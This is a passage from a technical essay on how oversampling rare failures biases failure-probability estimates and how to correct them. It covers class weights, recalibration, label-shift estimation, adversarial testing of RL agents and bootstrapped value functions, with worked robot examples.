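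Class weights solve this problem because they restore the balance of the original population in the loss. With enough data, the weighted model reaches the same approximation as a model trained on the full population. Its estimates are noisier, however, because the few remaining successes must represent all the others. King and Zeng judge this loss of precision to be small. They generally prefer weighting when researchers know the true event rate and also correct the standard errors, which are badly wrong when calculated the usual way.

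Fithian and Hastie propose sampling the most informative cases instead. The developer first fits a rough pilot model that gives each case a probability p̃(x). She then keeps a failure with probability 1 − p̃(x) and a success with probability p̃(x), so surprising outcomes are the most likely to stay in the sample. This changes the odds by a factor that varies with x:

k(x) = (1 − p̃(x)) / p̃(x)

Because she knows k(x) for every case, she can still divide it out by adding the pilot model's log-odds to those of the new model. If the logistic model has the right form and the pilot is accurate, the estimates have only twice the variance of those from a model fitted to all the data, even when the sample is a tiny fraction of the log. If the model is too simple, the estimates still approach the same approximation that the full data would give, provided that the pilot's estimates do too.

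The same idea applies to any sampling rule that depends on the input and the outcome. For each x, the developer needs to know the probability that she kept a failure and the probability that she kept a success, and k(x) is the first divided by the second.

### Loss weights can fade in large networks

A large neural network is often flexible enough to classify every training example correctly, and class weights may then stop working.

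In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights gave the same label about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

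The reason lies in how the log loss behaves for examples that the network already classifies correctly. If the network gives the correct class log-odds of m, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m), which is close to e^−m when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^−m = e^−(m − ln w)

so the weight has the same effect as a shift of ln w in the log-odds. For the robot, the weights of the two classes differ by a factor of 999, which is a shift of 6.9. This is a large shift when typical log-odds are 1 or 2, but it hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. A network that can separate the classes keeps increasing its log-odds, because doing so always lowers the loss a little more.

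Byrd and Lipton drew on earlier proofs for linear networks. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training gradually moves it to the position that leaves the widest gap between them. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect of the weights fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of the weights depends partly on how they affect this gap.

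In one experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor, which should have cancelled the imbalance. But the network still assigned more images to the class with more training examples. A developer who discards most of the successes in her training data and relies on weights to restore the true failure rate could have the same problem with her failure classifier.

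The experiments measured which class the network chose, not whether its probabilities were calibrated. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences. With extreme weights, its decisions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Class weights may therefore work well in a network that stops training early.

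Penalising large parameters also preserved some of the effect, because the penalty stops the log-odds from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, helped in one type of network, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference. A developer cannot tell from these results how strong a penalty would produce exactly the right probabilities.

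All these methods assume that the model's outputs reflect failure rates in the training data, but a network that has memorised its data outputs values close to 0 or 1 instead. If the network's log-odds for a training example reach 40, adding an ln k of 6.9 during training makes no practical difference. Subtracting ln k afterwards has the same limitation, although the correction cannot fade during training.

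### Rescaling passes on overconfidence

A network can be overconfident without having memorised everything. Suppose the network for the robot with k = 999 doubles the correct log-odds for its balanced training data.

| Actual probability in use | Correct output on balanced data | Overconfident output | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
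| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.092 |

The rescaled probability is ten times too low for the safest of these situations and nine times too high for the most dangerous. Subtracting ln k shifts every log-odds value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the network's errors in log-odds. The difference between 0.91 and 0.99 looked minor on the balanced data, but when probabilities are small, an error of d in the log-odds multiplies the probability by about e^d.

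*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* states that logit adjustment gives unbiased predictions only if the model is calibrated on its training distribution. One way calibration can fail is that a network behaves as if the classes had different frequencies from those in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses this by using the network's average prediction for each class in place of the recorded frequency. This improved the results of six existing methods by 0.22 to 1.48 percentage points on one set of images and of six methods by 0.41 to 1.67 points on another. For a failure classifier, it would correct k when the average prediction is off, but it could not fix the overconfident network in the table, which needs its log-odds halved.

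### Recalibrating on data from ordinary use

One simple way to correct both kinds of error is to compare the model's outputs with the outcomes of runs it did not train on. The developer uses these runs to estimate the calibration intercept a and slope b, then corrects the model's log-odds with the fitted line. If the model is perfect for its training data, the fit gives a = −ln k and b = 1, which is the rescaling formula. For the overconfident network above, it gives a = −6.9 and b = 0.5, which recovers the correct probabilities. Adjusting only a, as Carriero and colleagues did, would not have recovered them.

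Phelps and colleagues compared several ways to do this in a simulation with about 22 events per 10,000 cases. They kept 0.23 percent of the non-events, so k was about 435. Platt's scaling, a common method, fits a logistic regression directly to the model's output. They proved that it cannot correct even a perfect model after undersampling, because the required correction is a shift in the log-odds. They therefore also tested the version above, which uses the log-odds of the output instead, and a version that replaces the straight line with a smooth curve. Isotonic regression, another alternative, fits a series of steps that never go down.

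The table shows the typical error (root mean squared) in the corrected probabilities, in units of 0.0001. The average true probability is about 22 in these units. All methods except rescaling by k use corrections fitted to a million separate cases.

| Correction | Perfect model | Outputs too close to 0.5 | Outputs too extreme | Small random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by k | 0.0 | 14.4 | 88.1 | 6.2 |
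| Platt's scaling | 3.9 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Line in the log-odds | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Curve in the log-odds | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Rescaling by k is best for a perfect model and nearly as good as the alternatives when the errors are small and random. For an overconfident model, the typical error after rescaling is four times the average probability being estimated. Platt's scaling does best when the outputs are too close to 0.5, but the simulation gave those outputs exactly the shape that the method assumes. Phelps and colleagues recommend the curve as a general choice because it performs reasonably well with every kind of model.

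The advantage was smaller in their test on real data. They trained a small neural network to identify a type of forest cover that made up 7.14 percent of 38,500 cases, and kept a tenth of the other cases for training. The total log loss on the test data was 493 with either the line or the curve, 500 with rescaling by k, 519 with isotonic regression, and 523 with ordinary Platt scaling. The network was evidently close to calibrated on its training mix, and k was only 10.

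The data for this final fit must have the failure rate of ordinary use. In the delivery robot's balanced data, 60 of the 70 wet runs end in failure, so the output of 0.857 looks perfectly calibrated. Fitting the line to a held-out part of those data would give a = 0 and b = 1, which would leave the probabilities inflated. The developer should therefore set aside a random part of the original log before she discards or copies any runs. If she has only balanced held-out data, she can weight the runs to match the failure rate in ordinary use, or use them to correct the model's overconfidence and then subtract ln k.

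How flexible the correction should be depends mainly on the number of failures in the held-out data. Phelps and colleagues tried using 100,000 cases, with only about 220 events, instead of a million. For a perfect model, the curve's typical error rose from 0.6 to 4.5 units, while the line's rose only to 1.8. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would need 220,000 held-out runs to produce as many failures, so most developers of such systems will have to use the line or rescale by k alone.

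## What if the failure rate in use is unknown, or the failures themselves differ?

Dividing the odds by k removes the inflation only if the developer knows π, the failure rate in use. When the corrected probabilities are small, they are off by almost the same factor as her estimate of π. If she takes π to be 0.002 and it is really 0.001, her corrected probabilities will be about twice as high as they should be.

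Anyone who can see how each run ended can estimate the failure rate in use, π, by counting failures. But a delivery company may never hear that a parcel arrived broken, and if a robot stops at every alarm, no one learns whether it would have fallen. Statisticians have ways to estimate π from unlabelled data, which record the situations but not the outcomes. These methods assume prior shift, meaning that only the failure rate differs between training and use. Several common ways of collecting failures break that assumption.

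### Estimating the failure rate from unlabelled runs

The simplest method counts alarms. Let r be the share of runs that a classifier flags in use. Some flagged runs are failures and the rest are false alarms, so

r = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the classifier flags and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of successes that it flags. Under prior shift, both rates are the same in training and in use, because they depend only on what failures and successes look like. Solving for π gives

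π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The delivery robot from the last section fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a wet floor can serve as the flag. In the balanced training data, 60 of the 100 failures and 10 of the 100 successes happened on wet floors. In the full log, 10.5 percent of runs happened on wet floors. The formula gives a failure rate of (0.105 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.01, which matches the actual rate of 100 in 10,000.

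*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this method to many classes by replacing the two rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each class. The paper traces the idea to epidemiologists in 1966. The classifier can be biased or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever TPR and FPR differ.

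The main alternative uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. It comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and works as follows:

1. Set the estimate π̂ to the training failure rate π′.
2. Divide the odds of every unlabelled run's output by k, calculated as if π̂ were the true failure rate.
3. Replace π̂ with the average of the corrected probabilities.
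4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π̂ stops changing.

The procedure is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), and it looks for the failure rate that makes the unlabelled data most likely.

For the delivery robot, EM starts at 0.5 and the first three rounds give 0.365, 0.264 and 0.195. The estimate is still 0.056 after ten rounds, although it eventually reaches 0.01. Progress is slow because the floor condition only weakly predicts the outcome, and a developer who stops early gets an estimate too close to the training rate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a lower peak and the developer can use a faster optimiser.

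### EM needs a calibrated classifier

EM treats the outputs as correct probabilities for the training mix. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the outputs are calibrated on the training mix and the confusion matrix is invertible. They also gave a two-class example in which the error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the size of the shift.

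That error is serious when failures are rare. Suppose that in balanced data flagged runs fail 90 percent of the time and unflagged runs 10 percent, but the classifier outputs 0.91 and 0.09. If π is 0.001, EM converges to 0.013, which is 13 times too high. If the outputs are 0.89 and 0.11, EM converges to zero.

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with two versions of the confusion-matrix method, one of which pulls the estimate towards "no shift" to reduce noise. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 unlabelled images and very uneven class frequencies. The figures are median squared errors in the importance weights, in units of 0.0001.

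| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Confusion matrix, pulled towards no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Temperature scaling plus a constant for each class | 2.2 | 10.4 | 9.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all the network's scores by one number, which reduces overconfidence but can leave the average prediction for a class too high or too low. EM did best when the calibration also included a constant for each class. EM also beat the other methods when each class's scores were scaled separately without constants, but its error was then 7.5. For a failure classifier, temperature scaling plus constants means fitting both the intercept and the slope of the calibration line in the log-odds. The developer should fit it on held-out data with the same failure rate as the training data before running EM. Alexandari and colleagues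 also recommend using the average calibrated output on the held-out data as π′, so that EM returns the original rate when nothing has changed.

Garg and colleagues found that the confusion-matrix method had 2 to 10 times the mean squared error of calibrated EM, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to the information lost when scores are reduced to flags, which treat scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. When they gave EM only the information in the confusion matrix, the two methods performed about equally well.

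EM's advantage over the confusion matrix nearly disappeared in the experiment closest to rare failures. When Alexandari and colleagues reduced one handwritten digit to 1 percent of the images, the errors with the best calibration were 5.2 for EM and 5.5 for the confusion matrix, in the units of the table. When the digit made up 90 percent of the images, the errors were 2.8 for EM and 33.8 for the confusion matrix.

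More recent methods build on the same ideas. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior distribution over the class frequencies to EM and adjust that prior to the data. On large image sets, they report up to 40 percent lower error than earlier methods, using KL divergence to measure how far the estimated frequencies are from the true ones.

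In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) count the labels of the most confident predictions, then correct the rest one at a time, in order of confidence, using the count so far. They report consistently better results than EM on two image sets. However, their method counts each case under its most likely label, which suits images that a network can nearly always identify. The delivery robot fails in only 6 percent of its runs on wet floors, so the method would count every run as a success even with the right correction.

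### Why rare failures defeat these methods

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, and π is 0.001. It flags a share of

r = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089

of the runs, so false alarms outnumber real failures by 11 to 1. With n unlabelled runs, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n) / (TPR − FPR)

For 10,000 runs this is 0.0012, which is larger than π. About one sample in five would give a negative estimate. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, but a failure rate of zero would make every corrected probability zero.

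To estimate π with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, the developer needs about 1.4 million unlabelled runs, even if she knows TPR and FPR exactly. She usually has to estimate them too. If the true FPR is 0.011 and she uses 0.010, her estimate of π is 0.0021, more than double the correct value. If the true FPR is 0.009, the estimate is negative. To limit the error from FPR to 10 percent of π, she needs about 1.25 million labelled successes. Errors in TPR matter much less, and 11 labelled failures would be enough to meet the same limit.

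Lipton and colleagues advise developers to build training sets with equal numbers of each class when they don't know how frequent each class will be in use. A developer who knows that failures are rare should not estimate FPR from a balanced set. The delivery robot's balanced sample contains 100 successes, of which 10 were on wet floors. If, by chance, only 7 had been on wet floors, the estimated failure rate would have been 6.6 percent rather than 1 percent. She can avoid this error by measuring FPR on the successes she left out of training.

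A stricter alarm also helps. If the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, the rates above imply that their averages are 3.6 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until FPR is 0.0001 then lowers TPR to 0.46 but removes most false alarms. The table shows how much data each alarm needs before each source of error, taken alone, falls to 10 percent of π.

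| Alarm | Unlabelled runs | Labelled successes | Labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.01, TPR 0.9 | 1,360,000 | 1,250,000 | 11 |
| FPR 0.0001, TPR 0.46 | 270,000 | 48,000 | 119 |

Using all the scores instead of a single threshold would reduce the number of unlabelled runs to about 220,000, if the developer knew both distributions exactly. No such refinement can do better than knowing the outcomes, and counting failures in labelled runs gives the same precision with about 100,000 runs, of which about 100 fail. Hu and Barria's theoretical limit for their estimator leads to the same number if the prior is flat and the classifier's probabilities average to π.

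An informative prior can reduce the noise, but the estimate may then depend mostly on the prior. In Hu and Barria's version of EM, the prior works like imaginary cases added to the data. With 10,000 runs and the first alarm in the table, adding one imaginary failure raises an estimate from 0.001 to about 0.0018.

Estimates from unlabelled data are therefore most useful for detecting large changes. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1 percent of patients in August and 5 percent in January. A sample of ten thousand patients is more than enough to detect that difference, but too small to distinguish a π of 0.0010 from one of 0.0015.

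### When the training failures differ from those in use

More data would not help if the failures in training and in use look different. As with SMOTE, the factor that multiplies the odds then varies with x. If the successes can differ too, it is

k(x) = k × [f̃(x)/f(x)] × [g(x)/g̃(x)]

where f and g describe failures and successes in use, and f̃ and g̃ describe those in the training data. The right correction depends on how the developer collected the failures.

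**Searching for dangerous situations.** In an adversarial search, the developer looks for situations in which the agent is likely to fail. If she records every outcome, including successes, the search changes how often each situation appears but not how often the agent fails in it. The model's probabilities are then already correct, and dividing the odds by k would make them too low. Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 33 episodes to make their humanoid fall when they searched, compared with 110,000 when they tested at random. If a developer trained a classifier on all the outcomes of such a search, dividing its odds by the apparent k of 3,400 would make small probabilities about 3,400 times too low.

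This holds only if x includes everything the search controls. If the search also picks strong winds and the model has no information about wind, the model will overstate the risk in ordinary weather. The probabilities are also wrong if the developer keeps only the failures from the search and mixes them with ordinary successes. The factor is then proportional to how often x occurs in the search divided by how often it occurs in use. To divide it out, she needs a record of how the search chose its situations and how often they led to failure.

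**Forcing faults in a simulator.** Suppose the failure rate in use, π, is 0.001, and 90 percent of a robot's failures in use are slips and 10 percent are motor faults. The developer forces faults in a simulator until half of the training runs are failures, split evenly between the two types. The overall k is 999, but the odds of a slip have risen 555-fold and the odds of a motor fault 4,995-fold. Dividing the predicted odds by 999 therefore puts the risk of a slip at about half its true value and the risk of a motor fault at about five times its true value.

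If the model predicts each type of failure separately, the developer can divide each type's odds, relative to success, by its own factor and add up the results, but she then needs to know how common each type is in use. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes estimating such frequencies from unlabelled data, on the assumption that only the mix of subclasses has changed. Each type is rarer than failure as a whole, so this requires even larger samples than those given above. Forced faults may also look different from natural ones. A simulated motor might stop instantly, whereas a worn motor might vibrate for minutes beforehand, and correcting the mix would not fix that difference.

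**Using failures of weaker agents.** Training tends to remove some kinds of failure faster than others. Suppose a robot spends half its runs on steep ramps and half on loose gravel, and its developer has improved it mostly on ramps. She trains a failure classifier on runs from the old version, then divides the predicted odds of failure by 31 to match the new version's overall failure rate.

| Surface | Old version fails | New version fails | Corrected prediction |
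|---|---|---|---|
| Steep ramp | 4% | 0.02% | 0.13% |
| Loose gravel | 2% | 0.18% | 0.07% |

The corrected predictions have the right average, 0.1 percent. But the predicted risk is almost seven times too high on ramps and almost three times too low on gravel, so ramps wrongly appear riskier than gravel. The correct factor is about 208 for ramps and 11 for gravel, so no single k can fix both.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

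Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on earlier versions of the humanoid, and did the same for a simulated racing car. They left out data from the start of training, when the agents failed very often. The predictor's inputs were the starting situation x, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. The last two together describe the agent (θ), so the predictor could learn that later versions fail less often.

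To explain why the approach can work, Uesato and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the failure probability is a product:

probability of failure = g(x) × h(θ)

In this formula, g measures how difficult the situation is, and h measures how failure-prone the agent is. Weak agents fail often enough that we can estimate g from their failures. The few failures of strong agents give a poor estimate of h, but the search needs only g.

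In this idealised case, old and new failures occur in the same mix of situations, and successes barely change as long as failures are rare, so a single k would be nearly correct. The ramp and gravel example shows what happens when the situation and the agent do not separate this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the product form does not hold exactly, and that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

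One of their experiments suggests that the mix of failures did change. They retested finished agents in the starting situations where earlier versions had failed. One of the five humanoids no longer fell in any of them. For the racing car, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in ordinary use, and the car didn't crash in any of those when retested. The experiment shows that a stored failure can describe a situation the current agent handles safely, but it doesn't measure how much f(x) changed.

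Uesato and colleagues write that the predictor "typically over-estimates failure probabilities" because it learned from weaker agents, but they don't report by how much. The humanoid's predictor has a second source of inflation. It averages the outcomes of the 32 most similar recorded episodes, giving closer episodes more weight, then adds a constant that pulls the result towards 0.5 when none of the episodes is very similar. A completely unfamiliar situation would therefore score about 0.5, even though the agent almost never falls. This inflation depends on how unusual the situation is, so dividing by k cannot remove it.

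### Testing whether the failures have changed

Lipton and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labelled cases from use. The developer weights her labelled training cases so that each class has its estimated frequency in use. She then compares the average features of the weighted cases with those of unlabelled cases from use. Under prior shift, the two averages should differ only by chance.

She can run a simpler version by estimating π at several alarm thresholds. Under prior shift, the estimates should all agree, so differences larger than their standard errors are evidence against prior shift. A single threshold cannot provide this evidence, because some value of π fits any flag rate between FPR and TPR. For example, if an X-ray machine began to produce more shadows, the pneumonia classifier would flag more patients, and the estimate of π would rise even if pneumonia had not become more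 common.

Both tests mainly check the successes. When π is 0.001, even a complete change in what failures look like alters the frequency of any pattern in the unlabelled data by at most 0.1 percentage points. The developer will notice such a change only if the new failures look unlike anything she has seen before.

Unlabelled data also cannot show that the definition of a class has changed. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six tumour types and applied it to patients whose records used a standard with only five. EM still assigned 7.5 percent of patients to the missing type, compared with 9.5 percent in the training data, and two methods designed to detect the missing label also failed. The EM estimate may still describe the tumours fairly well, because tumours of the missing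 type may well exist in those records under another label. A robot developer faces the same problem if her training data include stumbles as failures but her customer counts only falls.

### What labelled runs can repair

Labelled runs of the current agent under ordinary conditions give an estimate of π that does not depend on any assumption about old failures. Ten thousand runs of a robot with a failure rate of 0.001 contain about 10 failures, enough to estimate π to within about 30 percent. If none of the ten thousand runs fails, π is below 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence.

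A few failures can also expose a large error in the predicted mix of failures. For the robot on ramps and gravel, 10,000 runs would produce on average one failure on ramps and nine on gravel, but the corrected model predicts about seven and three. Refitting only the calibration intercept would not help, because the average predicted probability is already right. The developer would have to estimate a separate correction for each surface or retrain the model with the new failures. Ten failures are enough to estimate only a few corrections, so she should choose the groups based on what she knows has changed.

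For an agent that fails as rarely as the humanoid, random testing is too slow. Uesato and colleagues therefore use the predictor to decide which situations to test, and then correct for that choice:

1. Draw a situation x from ordinary use and accept it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is now the predictor's output. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the current agent in the accepted situation. Record 1/√f(x) if it fails and 0 if it succeeds.
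3. Average the recorded numbers over all the runs.
4. Multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary situations, which requires no further runs.

The resulting estimate of π is unbiased even if the predictor is badly wrong, provided that the predictor's output is above zero wherever the agent can fail. The actual outcomes determine the estimate, and the predictor affects only how many runs are needed. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes they needed to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 percent of the time. The humanoid required 15,000 instead of 510,000, and the racing car 750 instead of 11,000.

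Multiplying all the predictor's outputs by the same constant doesn't change the estimate's expected value or its accuracy. Oversampling, however, multiplies the odds by k, which brings high probabilities closer together. With correct probabilities, the procedure accepts a situation with a risk of 0.1 ten times as often as one with a risk of 0.001. If k is 999, the predictor outputs 0.99 and 0.5 for these situations, and the procedure accepts the first only 1.4 times as often. Dividing the odds by even an approximate k before testing restores most of the difference.

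The estimate is least reliable when the predictor gives a very low score to situations in which the agent does fail. Most samples will then miss those failures and give too low a value, while an occasional sample will include one with a huge weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the selected ones and using the random estimate if the random tests turn up several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. The developer can also use the weighted runs to refit the calibration line for the current agent, because the weights restore the frequencies of ordinary use.

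## Does oversampling failures bias a value function learned by bootstrapping?

The corrections described so far apply to models that learn from finished runs. A value function trained by bootstrapping learns from single steps and its own estimates. Whether oversampling biases it depends on which data the developer repeats.

If training only updates dangerous states more often, a table with one value per state stays correct. Repeating whole episodes that ended in failure multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor k in every state, so dividing the odds by k corrects them. Repeating only the steps that led directly into failure causes an error that grows with the number of steps remaining, and no single k can remove it. The derivations and numerical examples below are original unless otherwise cited.

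### What a table learns from its data

Assume that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed, every run eventually ends, and the model is a table with one entry per state. Temporal-difference learning moves each entry slightly towards its target. With small enough steps, the entry settles at the average target over all the transitions sampled from that state.

Let P(s′|s) be the actual probability of moving from s to s′, and P̃(s′|s) the share of training transitions from s that lead to s′. The table converges to

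Ṽ(s) = Σ P̃(s′|s) × Ṽ(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states, Ṽ is 1 at a failure, and Ṽ is 0 when a run ends safely. This is the exact failure probability of an imaginary agent that moves with probabilities P̃. The table is therefore biased only if oversampling makes P̃ differ from P in a way that changes the chance of failure.

### Updating dangerous states more often

Suppose the developer updates the states near a staircase ten times as often as the rest, but draws each next state at its natural frequency. Then P̃ equals P, so the table converges to the correct values.

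The choice of states must not depend on what happened next. If the table stores V(s), the choice must not depend on the action either, because favouring some actions would make the table describe an agent that takes them more often. This second restriction doesn't apply to a table of Q(s, a), the probability of failure after taking action a in state s, because it has a separate entry for each action.

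When a model cannot represent every state separately, updating some states more often also changes its estimates for others. Suppose a robot's sensors cannot distinguish firm ground from loose gravel. The next step ends in failure with probability 0.001 on firm ground and 0.1 on gravel, and 1 percent of the robot's steps are on gravel. With natural sampling, the shared estimate is 0.002. If the developer updates both surfaces equally often, it is 0.05, which is 25 times too high on average, although every target was correct. She can avoid this by giving each state an importance weight.

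Extra updates can also make learning unstable. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might give state A the value θ and state B the value 2θ. A always leads to B, and B always leads to a safe end, so the correct θ is 0. An update at A moves θ towards a target of 2θ, which raises θ in proportion to its size. An update at B moves 2θ towards 0, which lowers θ by four times as much, because the error is twice as large and the estimate is twice as sensitive to θ. The agent visits A and B equally often, so θ shrinks to zero under natural sampling, but any positive θ grows without limit if the developer updates A more than four times as often as B.

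*Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this danger disappears. It measures the distance between two value functions as their average squared difference, weighted by a distribution over states and actions. It proves that a round of bootstrapped updates always multiplies this distance by at most the discount factor γ only if the weights match how often the policy visits each state and action. The theorem holds for long-run visiting frequencies. The paper defines the frequencies with later visits discounted, and for those the guaranteed factor is √γ, weaker but still below 1. Other weightings lose this guarantee but may still work, and a value function stored as a table converges under any weights that leave no state out.

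Sinha and colleagues then gave more weight to states that the current policy visits often, which is the opposite of oversampling dangerous states. In a chain of five states, their method needed an average of 120 steps to reach a given accuracy, compared with 182 when training favoured large errors. It learned from fewer samples than other weighting methods on four of five simulated control tasks with one algorithm and on all five with another. But they wanted a policy that performs well, and errors in common states matter most for that. A developer who wants accurate estimates in rare, dangerous states has a reason to accept larger errors elsewhere.

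The effect of state weighting on large neural networks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues remark that a network with enough parameters can reduce the error to zero everywhere, so the weights should hardly matter, although researchers have found practical gains from them. The benefit of varied data can also outweigh the harm from mismatched state frequencies. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that training from a replay buffer, which mixes the experience of many past policies, gave a lower error on the current policy's states than training on fresh data alone.

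### Repeating whole failed episodes

Now suppose the developer copies every failed episode until it appears k times, and leaves one copy of each successful episode. An episode that passes through s fails with probability V(s), so the average number of copies is

g(s) = 1 − V(s) + kV(s)

An episode that moves from s to s′ has g(s′) copies on average. The share of training transitions from s that lead to s′ is therefore

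P̃(s′|s) = P(s′|s) × g(s′) / g(s)

The average of V(s′) over the next states is V(s), so the average of g(s′) is g(s), and these shares therefore add up to 1. Copying failures makes dangerous next states look more common than they are.

The learned values are too high as well, and the two distortions fit together exactly. Try the usual formula for inflated probabilities, Ṽ(s) = kV(s) / g(s). The average target at s is then

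Σ P(s′|s) × [g(s′) / g(s)] × [kV(s′) / g(s′)] = [k / g(s)] × Σ P(s′|s)V(s′) = kV(s) / g(s)

The factor g(s′) cancels, and the average target equals the value we started with. The estimated odds of failure are therefore k times too high in every state, as they are for a classifier trained on finished runs.

The delivery robot, which failed in 100 of 10,000 runs, is a numerical example of the cancellation. Each run now starts at a depot and continues onto a wet or a dry floor. The developer copies each failed run until it appears 99 times.

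| State | Runs in the log | Runs after copying | Actual failure rate | Learned failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 1,050 | 6,930 | 0.057 | 0.857 |
| Dry floor | 8,950 | 12,870 | 0.0045 | 0.308 |
| Depot | 10,000 | 19,800 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

After copying, 35 percent of runs from the depot lead to a wet floor, up from 10.5 percent. The bootstrapped estimate at the depot is 0.35 × 0.857 + 0.65 × 0.308 = 0.5, and dividing its odds by 99 gives the correct probability, 0.01. If the developer had combined the inflated floor values with the natural 10.5 percent, the estimate would have been 0.365, and the same division would have given 0.0058. The correction therefore works only if the estimate uses the distorted transition frequencies.

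When k is very large, almost all the remaining episodes are failures, g(s′)/g(s) approaches V(s′)/V(s), and the formula for P̃ approaches the Doob transform from probability theory. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (Coghi and Garrahan, 2025) reviews this transform, which gives a process that always reaches a chosen event and has the same distribution of paths as the original process's runs that reach it. *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) derives the same ratio from conditional probabilities. Coghi and Garrahan also consider "soft conditioning", which changes the probabilities of whole paths without discarding any. Copying failures k times is a simple case.

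Rescaling repairs the value function but nothing else trained on the copied episodes. A model of how the floor affects the robot would still predict too many wet floors. Agents trained to imitate the actions in successful episodes have a related problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay a random amount. Agents that imitate high-scoring episodes choose badly even with unlimited data, because selecting those episodes selects lucky outcomes along with good actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the goal used for evaluation. It finds that imitating successes improves the policy cautiously when the two match. That result concerns the choice of actions, though, and does not correct the event frequencies in the selected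 episodes.

### Discounting breaks the cancellation

Many value functions discount later failures. In the discounted value V_γ(s), a failure after N steps counts as γ^N instead of 1. Copying failed episodes k times changes it to

Ṽ_γ(s) = kV_γ(s) / g(s)

The number of copies of a run depends on whether it failed, no matter how late, so g(s) still contains the undiscounted V(s). Therefore, the odds of Ṽ_γ are not k times the odds of V_γ.

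Suppose a robot is in a state where it has a 0.5 probability of failing, and any failure happens exactly 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the correct discounted value is 0.183. If k = 99, the learned value is 0.362, and dividing its odds by 99 to correct for the oversampling gives 0.0057, which is 32 times too low. The error is small in very safe states, where kV is far below 1, but large in the states where the developer most needs a warning.

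She can repair this by also learning the undiscounted value from the same copied data. Substituting the usual correction for V into g gives

V_γ = Ṽ_γ / [Ṽ + k(1 − Ṽ)]

In the example Ṽ is 0.99, so the formula gives 0.362 / 1.98 = 0.183. Alternatively, she can treat the discount as a chance of stopping. Before copying anything, she cuts each recorded episode short with probability 1 − γ at every step and counts only failures that happened before the cut. The discounted value is then the ordinary failure probability of the shortened episodes, so copying failures multiplies its odds by k. She should then leave γ out of the targets, because the cuts already apply the discount.

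### A different policy breaks it too

The cancellation also assumes that the value function describes the agent that produced the data. Q-learning violates this assumption. Its target uses the best available next action, whatever the recorded agent did. For rewards this is the action with the highest value. For failure probabilities it is the one with the lowest, so the learned value is

Q̃(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × [g(s′) / g(s, a)] × min Q̃(s′, a′)

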